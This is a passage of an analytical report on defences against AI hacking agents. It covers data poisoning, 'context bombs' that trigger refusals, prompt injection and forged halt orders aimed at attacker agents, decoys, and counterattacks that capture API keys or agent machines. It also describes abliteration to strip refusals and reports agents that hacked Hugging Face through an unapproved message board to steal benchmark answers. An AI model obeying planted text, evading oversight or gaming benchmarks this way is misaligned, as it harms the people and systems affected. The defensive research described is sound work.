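Defenders can avoid much of this harm by poisoning only data that an outsider would have to steal. *Making Theft Useless* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes AURA, a system that does this for knowledge graphs. These are databases that store facts as links between items, such as a drug and the disease it treats, and a language model can look up the relevant links before it answers a question. AURA adds false items and links and gives every entry an encrypted tag. The owner's software has the key and removes the false entries from whatever it looks up, but a thief's software cannot tell which entries are false.

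AURA searches for the smallest set of items that touches every link in the graph, to keep the number of additions small. It attaches plausible falsehoods to those items and keeps the falsehoods that most change a language model's answers. Wang and colleagues tested it on four datasets with four language models. Systems that used a stolen copy were about 5% accurate, while the owner's answers stayed the same and took at most 14% longer. Automatic cleaning left about 80% of the false entries in place, and the thief's accuracy rose only to 17.7%.

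Wang and colleagues argue that a thief would have no reason to clean the graph better, because anyone with enough experts to check all of it could have built one instead of stealing it. This argument is weaker if AI models can do the checking cheaply. AURA comes closer than Nightshade or Poison Fountain to the problem of hacking agents, because it assumes that someone may break in and copy the data. But it targets whoever uses the data afterwards, and does not harm the agent that copied it. AURA also takes effect when a model looks something up in the graph, so the results don't show whether the false entries would harm a model trained on it.

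*Train in Vain* (2026) describes a way to poison source code without breaking it, by adding fragments that don't affect the running program but do influence a model trained on the text. A code model of 1.3 billion parameters became clearly worse once 10% of its fine-tuning data contained such fragments. One company's stolen code would rarely make up 10% of a training set, but it could make up nearly all of it if an attacker fine-tuned a model on that code to look for flaws.

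Distillation is also a kind of theft when a competitor collects a commercial model's answers without permission. This is somewhat relevant to hacking because, as Javaheri and colleagues note, it can give malicious actors a powerful model without the original's safeguards. But the defences mainly target rival developers and, unlike AURA, give customers no key, so the poison reaches them too. *DistillGuard* (2026) compared nine defences and found none that protected a model well without making it much less useful to customers. Poisoning reduced the answers' quality for customers faster than it reduced their value as training material.

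An even narrower target would be the transcripts of past intrusions that operators may keep for training. If a server produced false output during an attack, hardly anyone except the intruder would train on it. How much of it reached the model would depend on how the operator selected transcripts. An operator who kept only the steps that led to a confirmed success would discard most of the false leads.

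### Whether the prospect of poison would deter a developer

A developer who hears that a source may contain poison can still use it, clean it or go elsewhere. The rule from the previous section applies if *V* is what clean data would add to the model and *L* is the damage that poison would do. Javaheri and colleagues' results suggest that *L* can be very small. Their copy did better when it learned from mildly poisoned solutions before practising than it would have done with practice alone, so a developer who knew about the poison would still have had good reason to take the data. AURA is a better deterrent, provided that thieves have heard of such systems, because its stolen graph is close to worthless without the key. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) pursues antidistillation that is hard to detect, which may catch more copiers but gives them no warning.

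Zhang and colleagues recommend that developers use public announcements of poisoned websites to decide which pages to distrust. If a developer skips a site for this reason, the poison has deterred it from collecting that site's text, which may be all the owner wanted. But the developer will train on other pages instead, and the resulting model may be just as good at hacking.

A threat to poison training data would not apply to operators who rent or download a finished model, as GTG-1002 and the users of ARTEX did, because they have no training data of their own.

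An agent that gathers data to train its own successor would have more reason to worry, if it wanted the successor to pursue the same goals. Good benchmark scores would be little evidence that the successor had no trigger, since Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, against 58.3% for a clean model. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) describes how a model with a hidden loyalty could help to build later models and pass the loyalty on to them. The note is about attacks on AI companies, but an agent that trained on material from its victims' networks would run a similar risk.

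Forethought's preferred protection is to keep a tamper-proof record of all training data, filter the data and audit the finished model. An agent that could train a successor could take the same precautions, or leave out everything it had collected on hostile networks. Leaving that data out would mean losing some useful training material, but the agent could keep breaking into those networks.

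## Planting text that makes an attacking model stop

One kind of text planted inside a network can stop an agent during a break-in by triggering the safety measures that AI companies build into their products. A defender puts a short passage on a forbidden subject, such as dangerous biology, where hardly anyone but an intruder would look. When the agent opens it, the passage enters the agent's context and the model refuses to continue. Tracebit, a company that sells decoys, calls such a passage a context bomb. By October 2026, Tracebit was also using the term, in *Making attacking agents pay with Context Bombs*, for traps that waste an attacker's time and money.

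### How a passage of text ends an attack

A model learns during training to refuse certain requests, and this behaviour is stored in its weights. The company that hosts the model may also run filters that check the text going in and out and end the conversation when they detect a banned subject. Tracebit's *Context Bombs Against Abliterated AI Models*, published in September 2026, stresses that these are separate layers of protection. Someone who downloads a model and runs it privately gets the learned refusals but not the host's filters.

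Either layer can stop an agent. Tracebit's *Context Bombs* (2026) describes a DeepSeek model that lists the secrets stored in a cloud account and opens the decoy. DeepSeek's service then returns an error instead of the agent's next command. Retrying may not help, because the passage is still in the context and the filter is likely to reject the next request too.

Criminals used the idea first. Tracebit cites the security firm Check Point, which in 2025 reported malicious software containing a message that told AI analysis tools the file was harmless. Another firm, Socket, found malicious software packages containing text meant to make such tools refuse to examine them.

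Finding a passage that works during an attack is harder than finding one that a chatbot will refuse to discuss. A chatbot may read almost nothing besides the forbidden request, but an agent partway through an intrusion has usually accumulated tens of thousands of tokens of other material. Most of the passages Tracebit tried had no effect in that setting. The company tested candidates on agents doing routine maintenance in a small imitation of a cloud account, then tried the best ones in a realistic attack. It mostly avoided passages about hacking, because an agent that has reached the decoy is evidently willing to hack.

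Passages on sensitive biology stopped the leading Western models. For Chinese models hosted by Chinese companies, the most effective passages were in Chinese and covered topics that are politically sensitive in China. Adding standard prompt-injection techniques, such as an urgent note addressed to the AI, often helped.

### Tracebit's July 2026 experiment

Tracebit set up an account on Amazon's cloud platform, Amazon Web Services (AWS), with about 300 resources that resembled a company's working systems. It deliberately misconfigured the account to open ten routes of attack. Some led only to stolen passwords or another user's permissions, while others gave full administrator control of the account.

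Five models attacked the account. Each received low-privilege login keys and instructions to act as a security tester, explore the whole account, do as much as possible without destroying anything, and stay hidden where it could. In one condition the account contained no decoys, and in the other the only difference was a fake secret that contained a context bomb and alerted the defender when anyone read it. The study covers 152 runs across both conditions.

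| Model | Result measured | Without context bomb | With context bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Full administrator access | 93% | 0% |
| GLM 5.2 | Full administrator access | 64% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Any of the ten routes | 90% | 0% |
| DeepSeek 4 Pro | Any of the ten routes | 100% | 13% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Any of the ten routes | 80% | 22% |
| All five | Full administrator access | 57% | 5% |
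| All five | Administrator access and a lasting foothold | 36% | 1% |
| All five | Any of the ten routes | 91% | 15% |

These are large effects for one short piece of text, but they are more certain for the five models together than for any one of them. If Tracebit divided the runs evenly, each model had about 15 runs in each condition. An agent with a true success rate of 18% would fail all 15 about one time in 20, so Opus may have a small chance of success even though it had no successes in the test.

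The clean account had no decoy, so the experiment does not separate the effect of the text from that of the decoy itself. A fake secret with harmless contents would have made a better comparison. The decoy alone probably explains little, though. *Context bombs* (Cox, 2026), a summary for Tracebit's customers, reports that ordinary decoys in the company's previous study gave defenders about eight minutes' warning but did not stop the agent.

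Agents that stopped had sometimes done minor damage first, depending on where they looked. The fake secret hindered the most serious attacks most, because they required wide exploration that nearly always led the agent to it. Tracebit's instructions also encouraged that exploration. An agent sent to copy one particular database might never open the fake secret, and the study does not include such a case.

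The passage stopped Opus even though Anthropic had granted an exemption that relaxed the model's restrictions on hacking so it could do security work. Tracebit had no such exemption for Anthropic's Fable model, whose safety measures blocked the test completely. Tracebit had also not yet managed to test OpenAI's models reliably.

Tracebit has a commercial interest in these results and now offers context bombs as an option in its product. It concedes that the technique will not stop every attacker. Help Net Security's *“Context bombs” can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found* (2026) notes as a further limit that the July study left out models with their safety training removed.

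### Why stopping an agent is not deterring it

The study measured degradation rather than deterrence. None of the models had any indication that the account might contain a context bomb, so the first of the five conditions for deterrence was missing. The agent also makes no decision when a host's filter ends a run, and a model that refuses is responding to text about biology or Chinese politics rather than to the break-in's possible risks and benefits.

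An operator who read the study might still hesitate, and the decision rule gives a rough idea of how much. Suppose control of the account is worth $10,000 to a criminal and anything less is worth nothing. At a success rate of 57%, a run pays for itself on average if it costs less than $5,700. At 5%, it has to cost less than $500. This makes the network a much worse target, but an automated attack that costs $20 is still worth launching.

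The operator can also try again. GLM 5.2 gained administrator access in 6% of runs despite the context bomb. If each attempt had the same independent chance, the probability of at least one success in *n* attempts would be

1 − 0.94^*n*,

which passes one half at the twelfth attempt. Whether an attacker gets twelve attempts depends on the defender. In Tracebit's experiment, no agent completed an attack route without setting off the alert, so a company that responds by cancelling the stolen keys could end the campaign after the first run. The context bomb gives the company more time to do this.

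### Attackers with uncensored models

The security writer Schneier (2026), in *Prompt Injections for Defense*, objects that the technique works only on agents with safety measures, and expects more attackers to run models that have none. Such models are easy to find. People make them through abliteration, which edits a model's weights to make refusals less likely. Anyone can do this to a model that is free to download, but not to Claude Opus, whose weights aren't public. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* reports that the abliterated models Tech Against Terrorism tested had almost no safety measures. Attackers don't need their own hardware, because a company sells access through a web browser to modified versions of models such as GLM-5.3, according to SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*.

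Tracebit took up this objection in September. It tested Qwen3.8-27B, a Chinese model with 27 billion parameters that anyone can download, and an abliterated version released by a group called Blackfrost AI. The July passages stopped neither model, which shows that safety training is not enough to make a model vulnerable to a particular passage. The test does not show that abliteration defeated the passages, because the original model also carried on.

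Tracebit then replaced the forbidden subject with a forged instruction telling the agent to halt. This is ordinary prompt injection, which doesn't depend on the model refusing, and in initial tests it stopped both the original model and the copy with its refusals removed. A reader of Schneier's blog had suggested that models without safety measures might be even easier to redirect. Removing refusals therefore protects an attacking model from planted text about forbidden subjects but may leave it exposed to forged instructions. The evidence for this is much thinner than for the July result because it comes from early tests on one fairly small model and its modified copy.

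Tracebit also ran the two versions a total of 82 times with nothing done to stop them. The abliterated version gained administrator access in 2.3% of its runs and the original in 20.5%, which is consistent with one success in 43 runs and eight in 39. The abliterated version also took more than twice as long to reach its first critical action. But Blackfrost had added its own standing instructions to the model, and the setups differed in other ways, so Tracebit does not attribute the whole gap to abliteration.

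Other evidence suggests that uncensored models can still be dangerous. In *I Asked 100 Agents to Hack Me*, Shankar (2026) had about 100 abliterated agents attack his own online accounts for five hours. They broke into three accounts through software flaws and two by guessing passwords, but not into his email, password manager or bank. Shankar did not run the unmodified models for comparison, so the experiment doesn't show whether abliteration made the agents worse at hacking.

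An attacker who switches to such a model gives up the strongest closed ones, though that disadvantage may be shrinking. In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that downloadable models were 6 to 10 months behind the best models in hacking ability, and it found a smaller gap in later tests. AISI cautions that these results do not predict whether downloadable models will match the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

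### CHeaT and the use of false information

Tracebit describes its July study as the first defensive use of context bombs it knows of, but *Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025) had already included refusal-triggering text among 15 techniques against hacking agents. The Ben-Gurion University team presented the work at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025, with a free tool called CHeaT that plants the text automatically. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (2024) had used prompt injection against such agents earlier. Other kinds of planted text do not depend on refusals.

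The three words of the title describe the text's purposes. Cloaking hides a valuable system or misleads the agent about it, for instance with a false record that all known flaws have been fixed. Honey attracts the agent to something that reveals the agent's presence, and can help distinguish a model from a human intruder. Traps slow the agent down or stop it, for example by sending it in circles or flooding its notes with useless leads. Eleven of the 15 techniques rely on false information rather than technical weaknesses of the model.

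Ayzenshteyn and colleagues began by showing agents individual pieces of planted text, using three hacking tools and four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Averaged over all techniques and locations, the text succeeded between 55% and 68% of the time, depending on the model. But for techniques based on false information, they counted an attempt as successful if the falsehood entered the agent's notes. An agent might write down a false lead and still complete its attack, so these figures are not comparable with Tracebit's.

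The researchers then tested whole attacks on 11 practice machines. PentestGPT, running on GPT-4o, tried to gain full control of each machine three times without the defence and three times with ten pieces of planted text. It never got past the first stage when the defence was in place, so the paper reports a 100% success rate for the defence.

This figure overstates the effect, because the agent often failed anyway. Without the defence, it completed every stage at least once on only five machines and made no progress on the two hard ones. GPT-4o was also far weaker than the models in Tracebit's test, let alone those that completed AISI's 32-step intrusion in 2026. CHeaT is good early evidence that several kinds of planted text can disrupt an agent, but its success rate is a poor guide to how well they would work against current models. Landymore (2026) reports in *You Know the Fearsome AI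 Hacker That's Terrorizing the World Right Now* that researchers misled ARTEX, which is a newer sign that the approach still works.

### Changed harnesses and relaxed filters

A commenter on Schneier's blog expects context bombs to be short-lived, because attackers will notice that their runs have stopped, read the logs and add filters. Tracebit has made such filters somewhat easier to write by publishing its passages, though it says it will keep adding new ones. Attackers can also redesign the harness so that several agents divide the work, as in ARTEX. A context bomb might then stop only the agent that reads it, unless that agent copies the passage into notes the others use.

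Ayzenshteyn and colleagues tested simple protections against planted text on GPT-4o. Refusal-triggering text combined with prompt injection worked 71% of the time against an unprotected agent, 56% when the harness restated the model's task, and 44% when the harness marked where outside text began and ended.

Stronger protections against planted text also made agents reject genuine material. When Ayzenshteyn and colleagues described their defences to an agent and told it to avoid them, the planted text's success rate fell from 84% to 1%. But the agent also rejected 94% of the genuine material it was shown, which would leave it unable to do much hacking. A combination of several detectors was more balanced, rejecting 25% of genuine material while 14% of the planted text still worked.

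The defender can take advantage of this by planting more text. If each piece works with probability *s*, the chance that at least one of *n* pieces works is

1 − (1 − *s*)^*n*.

With *s* at 14.19% and *n* at 10, this comes to 78%. The calculation assumes that the pieces work independently, but they may not, since an agent that recognises one trap could well recognise others written in the same style.

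The trade-off also varied between models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given the same description, rejected 44% of genuine material and fell for 15% of the planted text. These tests can't rule out that a newer model would be much better at telling genuine material from planted text. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning (2025) showed in *Cybersecurity AI* that text on a server could take over an AI hacking tool that examined it, and they then protected the tool with several layers of defences.

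The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has warned that prompt injection may never be fully preventable, according to Help Net Security, which would give defenders a lasting advantage. The warning applies more to the forged order that Tracebit used in September than to the July passages, which depend on what a particular model or host refuses to discuss. The host can change that at any time.

AI companies have a good reason to make such a change, because the same weakness lets criminals stop AI tools from analysing malicious software, as Socket found. A filter that could distinguish a request for dangerous information from a file that merely contains one would help people who examine malicious software, but it would also make context bombs less effective. Attackers may already be able to avoid some context bombs. Tracebit's political passages stopped Chinese models on Chinese companies' services,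 but an attacker could run a downloadable model elsewhere, without those companies' filters.

### The effect on a defender's own agents

A context bomb can also stop a legitimate agent. Many companies now use AI agents to manage their cloud accounts, and one of these could open the decoy by accident. Tracebit selected its passages partly for their ability to stop agents that were doing routine maintenance, so the danger is real. The July study does not report how often a legitimate agent would come across one.

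Tracebit suggests two precautions. The first is to choose passages that affect models the company does not use. A business that relies on Claude or GPT could plant political text aimed at Chinese models. This would suit a defence against ARTEX, since many of its operators use DeepSeek, but would protect the business less against an attacker who uses Claude, as GTG-1002 did. The company also has to account for the tools its contractors and employees use, which it may not know about.

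The other precaution is to put the passage where a legitimate agent has no reason to go. An agent repairing a fault usually needs one particular secret, whereas an intruder is more likely to open them all. This should reduce accidents, but some legitimate work, such as a security audit or a break-in investigation, also involves reading everything. An agent investigating a break-in might open the decoy because the alert had pointed to it, and the company would then lose its investigator during the attack.

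Defensive agents are vulnerable to text in the material they examine. AI Now, a research institute, showed that agents built by Anthropic and OpenAI could be made to run malicious code when asked to check the security of outside software. That attack used prompt injection rather than refusals, so the forged order from Tracebit's September study might affect a company's own agents similarly. Such an order may also be harder to limit to attackers' models, because it does not depend on a subject that only some models refuse to discuss.

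## Raising the attacker's costs with false leads and counterattacks

An operator whose agent stops at a forbidden passage loses one run and can start another a minute later. Some defenders therefore try to make the operator lose more on each run. They can plant false leads that use up the agent's time and tokens, and they can use the agent to reach the machine it runs on, where the operator may keep passwords and the key to the account that pays for the model. False leads mostly deny the attacker a success, while a counterattack is closer to punishment because it can leave the operator worse off than an ordinary failure would.

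### The cost of a successful attack

Suppose that one run costs the operator *c* in model fees and succeeds with probability *s*, and that a failed run does no other harm. The average profit from a run is *sV* − *c*, where *V* is again the value of a success. Attacking pays only if

*V* > *c* / *s*.

The right-hand side is the cost per success, because an operator needs 1/*s* runs on average to succeed once. A defender can raise it by making runs longer or more likely to fail. Raising it deters only attacks whose value lies between the old and new costs per success.

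In October 2026, Tracebit tested nine kinds of trap on seven models to measure the cost to the attacker. One trap drew agents into slow attempts to crack encryption, and another added waits and retries to a recovery service. Tracebit also planted a fake security report that labelled real targets as canaries, and a lure meant to get the agent to disclose its access and intentions.

The models attacked imitation company accounts on Amazon's cloud for up to two hours. Tracebit tries each technique ten times on every model, with a control for each, according to *Inside the Tracebit Deception Factory*. Without deception, an agent needs about 15 to 20 minutes to take over such an account completely. The control accounts in the October study contained ordinary canaries, which makes its comparison fairer than the one in July.

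With all nine traps in place, OpenAI's Astra ran for nearly nine times as long and completed fewer than half as many objectives, such as reading protected data or gaining extra permissions. Townsend (2026) reports in *‘Context Bombs’ Cut AI Attack Success by Misleading Agents With Fake Targets* that the traps reduced attack success by up to 91% and raised the cost of a successful attack 23-fold.

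To calculate the cost, Tracebit divided the money spent on models by the number of objectives they completed, and it included the money spent on runs that completed nothing. It left out GPT-5.6 Cyber because two of that model's runs lacked complete cost records. Let *c*₀ and *c*₁ be the average spending per run without and with the traps, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ the average number of objectives completed. The increase in cost per success is then

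*R* = (*c*₁ / *c*₀) × (*m*₀ / *m*₁).

If objectives fell by 91%, *m*₀/*m*₁ is about 11, and spending per run only had to double for *R* to reach 23. If objectives fell by half, spending per run had to rise 11.5-fold. The 91% figure is the largest reduction Tracebit found and may not describe the six models in the cost calculation. Much of the 23-fold rise in cost per success may come from attacks that failed, so each run did not necessarily become 23 times as expensive.

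The cost per success also becomes unstable when successes are rare. If the models completed only five objectives with the traps in place, one more would have lowered it by a sixth.

Real attacks can be very cheap. *The control panel behind a 100-site AI hacking spree has no login* (slabb, 2026) cites a Reuters report that AI agents broke into more than 100 companies at roughly $50 each. If Tracebit's traps had the same effect on that campaign, each break-in would cost $1,150. A criminal who earns $10,000 from a break-in would still make $8,850 instead of $9,950, and would probably carry on. One who earns $500 would lose money and should stop. The traps would therefore deter attacks on the least valuable targets first.

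An operator can also limit the waste by ending runs early. Tracebit's agents could run for two hours, but an operator who knows that a successful attack usually takes 20 minutes can stop every run after 30. This would save most of the fees spent on false leads, though the agent would still miss objectives while following them.

### Agents that left real targets alone

Unlike the time-wasting traps, the fake security report led some agents to stop early because they believed its warnings, leaving alone targets they could have exploited. This comes closer to deterrence than a refusal does, because the agents gave up on targets they believed to be traps. Tracebit found the effect in GPT-5.6 Cyber and in the Chinese models Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek. Astra, however, reached its objectives sooner when the report was present.

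The average time to the first objective may also fall without the agent getting faster, because Tracebit counts only runs that reached an objective. In one test of GPT-5.6 Cyber, six of the ten runs failed, so the average covered only the other four. If a trap mainly defeats slow runs, the average will fall even though the trap is working.

Tracebit also describes problems it had while building its test range. Agents noticed that the cloud was fake, found access left behind by earlier agents, and completed attacks that the scoring program missed. The company says it now gives every run a clean environment. Other teams have not yet repeated its October study.

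### When agents ignore false leads

Academic researchers had also found, a year earlier, that AI attackers go after decoys. *Perry* (Singer, Saquib and colleagues, 2025) presents a system for running scripted attackers and defenders in realistic imitation networks, and compares 55 combinations of attack, defence and network. Attackers driven by language models spent 88 to 92% of their commands on decoy machines. They stole data in 2 of 10 runs without decoys and in none of 10 runs with them.

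Ten runs are too few to show that the decoys prevented theft. Suppose decoys made no difference and two of the 20 runs would have succeeded anyway. The chance that both would fall among the ten undefended runs is

(10 × 9) / (20 × 19) ≈ 0.24,

or nearly one in four. The share of commands spent on decoys is firmer evidence of wasted effort, since each run contains many commands. Singer and colleagues also found that results depended heavily on the attacker's strategy. The same layered set of decoys delayed attackers by anything from 3% to 49%.

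A false lead wastes an attacker's time only if the agent follows it. *Optional Traps* (2026) tested a small hacking model on a web service that had a real weakness with decoys beside it. The model ignored every decoy and reached its target in six requests, both when the decoys were fixed and when they adapted. In the session without decoys, it found the same key but failed to use it before time ran out. Each condition was run only once, so the results show that an agent can skip decoys, but not how often it will. The next design replaced the real leak with bait so that the agent could not take the real one.

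Larger models can skip planted traps too. In *AgentSnare*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 13 fixed traps, based on tactics from earlier work such as CHeaT and Mantis, against four recent models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Each model attacked 15 web applications with and without the traps. The models found a working attack for 29 of the 60 combinations of model and application without traps, and for 29 with all 13 traps in place.

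The transcripts help explain this failure. Six of the traps were unrelated to what the agent was trying at the time, so it ignored them. Agents abandoned five more after one or two checks. The other two appeared when the agent already had a working attack and saw no reason to leave it. This result is hard to reconcile with CHeaT's reported 100% success rate, though that earlier test used a much weaker model.

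It is also less favourable than Tracebit's October result, perhaps because the tasks differed. Tracebit's agents explored a whole cloud account with several objectives, so they had many chances to follow a false lead. An agent attacking one web application needs only one flaw, and every promising sign of that flaw draws it away from the traps.

### Decoys that respond to the agent

AgentSnare tries to keep the agent engaged by building the decoy as the agent explores it. Clues in the web application lead the agent to what looks like a maintenance computer. When the agent looks for something that does not exist yet, a small language model invents it. For example, if the agent opens a configuration file, the model may write one that mentions a database. A separate program records every invented fact, so the database is there when the agent looks for it and has the same contents an hour later.

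To train the small model, Wang, Zhao and colleagues had another model play the attacker. At each step they generated several decoys, simulated how the attacker would respond to each, and kept the one that best kept it engaged. In the final test, the agents spent 49.9% of their tool calls on decoys. Agents claimed to have completed their task 724 times, and 648 of those claims were based on evidence from the decoy.

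The real weakness stayed open throughout, and agents kept spending some of their effort on it. Each run ended after 200 tool calls, so AgentSnare only had to distract the agent until then. An operator willing to pay for 2,000 calls might get a different result. Wang, Zhao and colleagues also tested Rouxii, an agent designed to look for honeypots. It compromised three of the 15 applications when they had no defence and none when they used AgentSnare, though it based fewer of its claims on false evidence than the ordinary agents did.

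*A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that diverts attackers from the real application. Before any attack, a language model reads the application's source code, predicts where an intruder will strike and plans decoys. Once a visitor uses a decoy or attacks a predicted weak point, a router sends all of that visitor's later requests to an isolated copy of the application, where a successful attack does not affect the real system.

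*AgentTrap* (Wang, Yu and Sun, 2026) places a decoy entry point beside the real one. A language model adapts the decoy's replies to what the agent tries and reveals more as the agent becomes more committed. The table shows how often attacks on the real target succeeded with each of the three systems.

| Defence | Attacker | Without defence | With defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentTrap | Eight public hacking agents | 46 of 48 | 38 of 48 |
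| AgentSnare | PentestGPT with four models | 29 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Gingerbread House | Claude Opus 4.8 | 26 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
| Gingerbread House | ARTEX, same tasks | 20 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Gingerbread House | ARTEX, new tasks | 15 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

The three systems cannot be ranked from these figures, because the teams used different targets and attackers. In the AgentSnare test, a success means at least one of three attempts worked. In the first ARTEX test, only 31 of the 40 defended runs were valid. Roh and colleagues used the 30 defended tasks on which ARTEX had succeeded without the defence, and put the upper end of the 95% interval for its true success rate at 11.6%.

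The Gingerbread House made ARTEX's attacks useless but did not make ARTEX much worse at attacking, since it still broke into the copy in about half of the defended runs. The router usually acted in time, after a median of five or six requests. But it identified each attacker by a separate connection set up for the experiment. A company would have to rely on something like a network address, which an attacker can change. Roh and colleagues also did not test whether blocking the attacker at the same moment would work as well. Blocking would be simpler, but it would show the attacker that it had been detected.

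The isolated copy can waste the operator's time as well as the agent's, if the agent reports a fake password or key and the operator tries to use it. ARTEX reported a planted fake secret as genuine on 30 of 120 defended tasks, and in 20 of those cases it had found no working attack. Claude Opus 4.8 never submitted a fake secret in 80 defended runs, so this effect may depend heavily on the agent.

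These defences also cost the defender money. AgentSnare's decoys used about 134,000 tokens per attack. With a leading commercial model, this would cost between $0.72 and $3.61, and an attacker can multiply that cost by opening many sessions at once. Wang, Zhao and colleagues avoided the fee by running their small model on a single graphics card. Planning a Gingerbread House cost a median of $2.00 to $2.40 per application, and its basic version made no model calls during an attack. Defences of this kind are affordable, but a defender who rents an expensive model to delay an attacker using a cheap one may spend more than the attacker does.

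### Counterattacks on the agent's machine

Most hacking agents can run programs on their own machines. If an agent runs a program supplied by its target, the target's owner may gain control of the agent's machine. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (2024) was an early attempt to use this weakness against attackers. Its system, Mantis, waits until an agent exploits a decoy and then sends the agent a planted instruction.

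Mantis had two versions. One trapped the agent in an endless series of pointless actions and tried to increase the amount of text it had to process. The other led the agent to open its own machine to the defender. The team reported that Mantis was over 95% effective against agents built on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They ran all the tests on isolated machines, partly because of the legal and ethical problems of hacking back.

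AgentTrap uses a milder form of counterattack. It tries to persuade the agent to hand over its API key, the code that gives it access to a commercial model billed to the operator's account. Wang, Yu and Sun captured the key in nine of 48 runs. All nine were among the 12 runs with CAI and PentestAgent, two of the eight agents. A defender who reported such a key to the model's provider might get the account closed, and the provider might be able to identify the operator.

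Agents running on Claude models recognised the request as an attempt to steal the key and refused. Another agent, Strix, ran its tools in a separate environment with no access to the key, so it could not have disclosed the key even if its model had agreed. An operator can therefore defeat this counterattack by using a more careful model or by keeping the key out of the environment where the agent runs its tools.

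In late November 2026 the security firm NebuSec published ArtexPot, a set of seven honeypots that counterattack ARTEX. *ARTEX Honeypots* (David, 2026) reports that the firm tested six of them three times with each of two models, DeepSeek and GPT-5.6. NebuSec's code ran inside ARTEX's container, the software enclosure the agent runs in, in 33 of 36 runs. NebuSec designed the seventh honeypot after studying those results, and it succeeded in all eight of its runs.

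NebuSec counted a run as successful only if four test programs finished, so a brief connection from the agent's machine was not enough. The container also held the operator's model key and database passwords, which means a real counterattack could have done serious damage. None of the successful honeypots used prompt injection, and direct prompt injection failed in all eight runs where NebuSec tried it. An operator who filters out planted instructions would still be exposed to the other traps.

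The tests covered one version of ARTEX with its default settings. Copies of the tool vary, and operators can change theirs now that NebuSec has published its code.

The investment firm a16z crypto had reported similar tests eight days earlier in *How I tricked a hacking agent into running my code*. According to Basis Desk's *a16z Crypto Traps AI Hacking Agents With Malicious Code* (2026), the firm's researcher worked in an offline laboratory and placed an untrusted program between the agent and its apparent target. Across roughly 100 trials with models such as DeepSeek and GLM, the share of agents that ran the program rose from under 10% to nearly 100% when the researcher made the program harder to inspect. The researcher attributes this to training that rewards the models for finishing tasks, which leads them to take shortcuts when a careful check would be slow.

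The Danish security company Baldur saw the same behaviour in ARTEX. Landymore reports that Baldur first led the agent to attack its own machine, which wasted the operator's tokens. The researchers then tried to get it to run a hostile program. ARTEX at first treated the program as a possible trap, but ran it once checking it became tedious. This gave the researchers control of the machine, because the agent was not isolated from the rest of it.

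### Who bears the cost

As with other kinds of poison, the operator bears most of the loss, not the agent. If a harness allows 200 tool calls, the agent gains nothing by finishing after 50, unless its instructions include saving money. A large bill or a stolen key can influence future attacks only if the operator notices it and connects it with the trap.

Operators will differ in how much these defences deter them. A criminal who attacks hundreds of small companies may give up if each success costs 23 times as much. A spy agency would hardly notice a bill of $1,150 for access to a foreign ministry, but it could care much more about a counterattack that exposed its tools, staff or other targets. Some operators pay nothing because they run their agents on somebody else's account with a stolen key, so a trap that wastes tokens harms the account's owner.

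AI agents sometimes attack without anyone having decided that they should. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data, over several days. The agents coordinated on a message board that OpenAI had not approved. PentesterLab (2026) explains the attack as a shortcut, since the agents could steal the answers to a benchmark instead of solving it. If Hugging Face had made the agents waste tokens, OpenAI would presumably have paid for them. An unusual bill might have alerted the company sooner, but the prospect of a bill could not have deterred OpenAI, because it had never ordered the attack.

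For many defenders, the time an attacker loses to a false lead will matter more than the money. An extra hour costs the attacker a few dollars in fees but may give a security team enough time to answer an alert and cancel a stolen password. This delay degrades the attack rather than deterring the attacker, and it helps the defender regardless of the operator's budget.

### Isolated machines and mistaken targets

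An operator can make most counterattacks harmless by running each task in a disposable environment that holds no passwords and has little network access. David recommends this for anyone who uses hacking agents, including legitimate testers. It would not stop an agent from wasting tokens, but a defender who took control would find little to damage and would lose access when the operator deleted the environment.

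Many current operators seem to be less careful. Basis Desk reports that in early November the security company Censys found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels open to the public internet. Counterattacks might work well against such people for a while, but they would be least effective against careful operators, who are probably more dangerous.

A trap can also harm authorised penetration testers, who increasingly use the same kinds of agent as criminals do. A counterattack on a tester's machine could expose confidential data belonging to the tester's other clients. A false lead such as Tracebit's fake report could mislead a tester's agent into leaving the company's most serious weaknesses out of its findings.

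Ordinary customers are at less risk, but the risk is not zero. After each of 117 defended runs, Roh and colleagues ran a program that behaved like a normal visitor. Their router never sent the program to the isolated copy, although it twice classed it as suspicious. But the program only followed links and did not log in, search or upload files as real users would. A customer sent to the copy by mistake would stay there, because the router cannot send them back.

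Counterattacks are even riskier because attackers often work through other people's machines. According to PentesterLab, the agent that attacked Hugging Face operated from an outside service for running code. A program that took over the system the agent was running on could have harmed that service or its other customers.

### The law on hacking back

The main American law on hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to send a program in order to damage one. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 applies to anyone who causes a computer to perform a function in order to gain access that they know is unauthorised. Neither law originally contained an exception for victims who strike back.

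Because the defender planted the program to gain access, arguing that the attacker's own agent chose to take and run it looks weak under the British wording. False leads that stay on the defender's network are much safer legally, since they do not enter or damage anyone else's machine. AgentTrap is harder to classify legally, because the agent sends the key voluntarily, but only after the defender has deceived it.

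NebuSec warns that unauthorised hacking back is illegal in many jurisdictions, and it describes ArtexPot as a tool for research and demonstration. It designed its public honeypot to collect basic information and then disconnect. Guy Amir, chief executive of Vision Security, warned that taking over an attacker's machine could lead to legal disputes in some countries.

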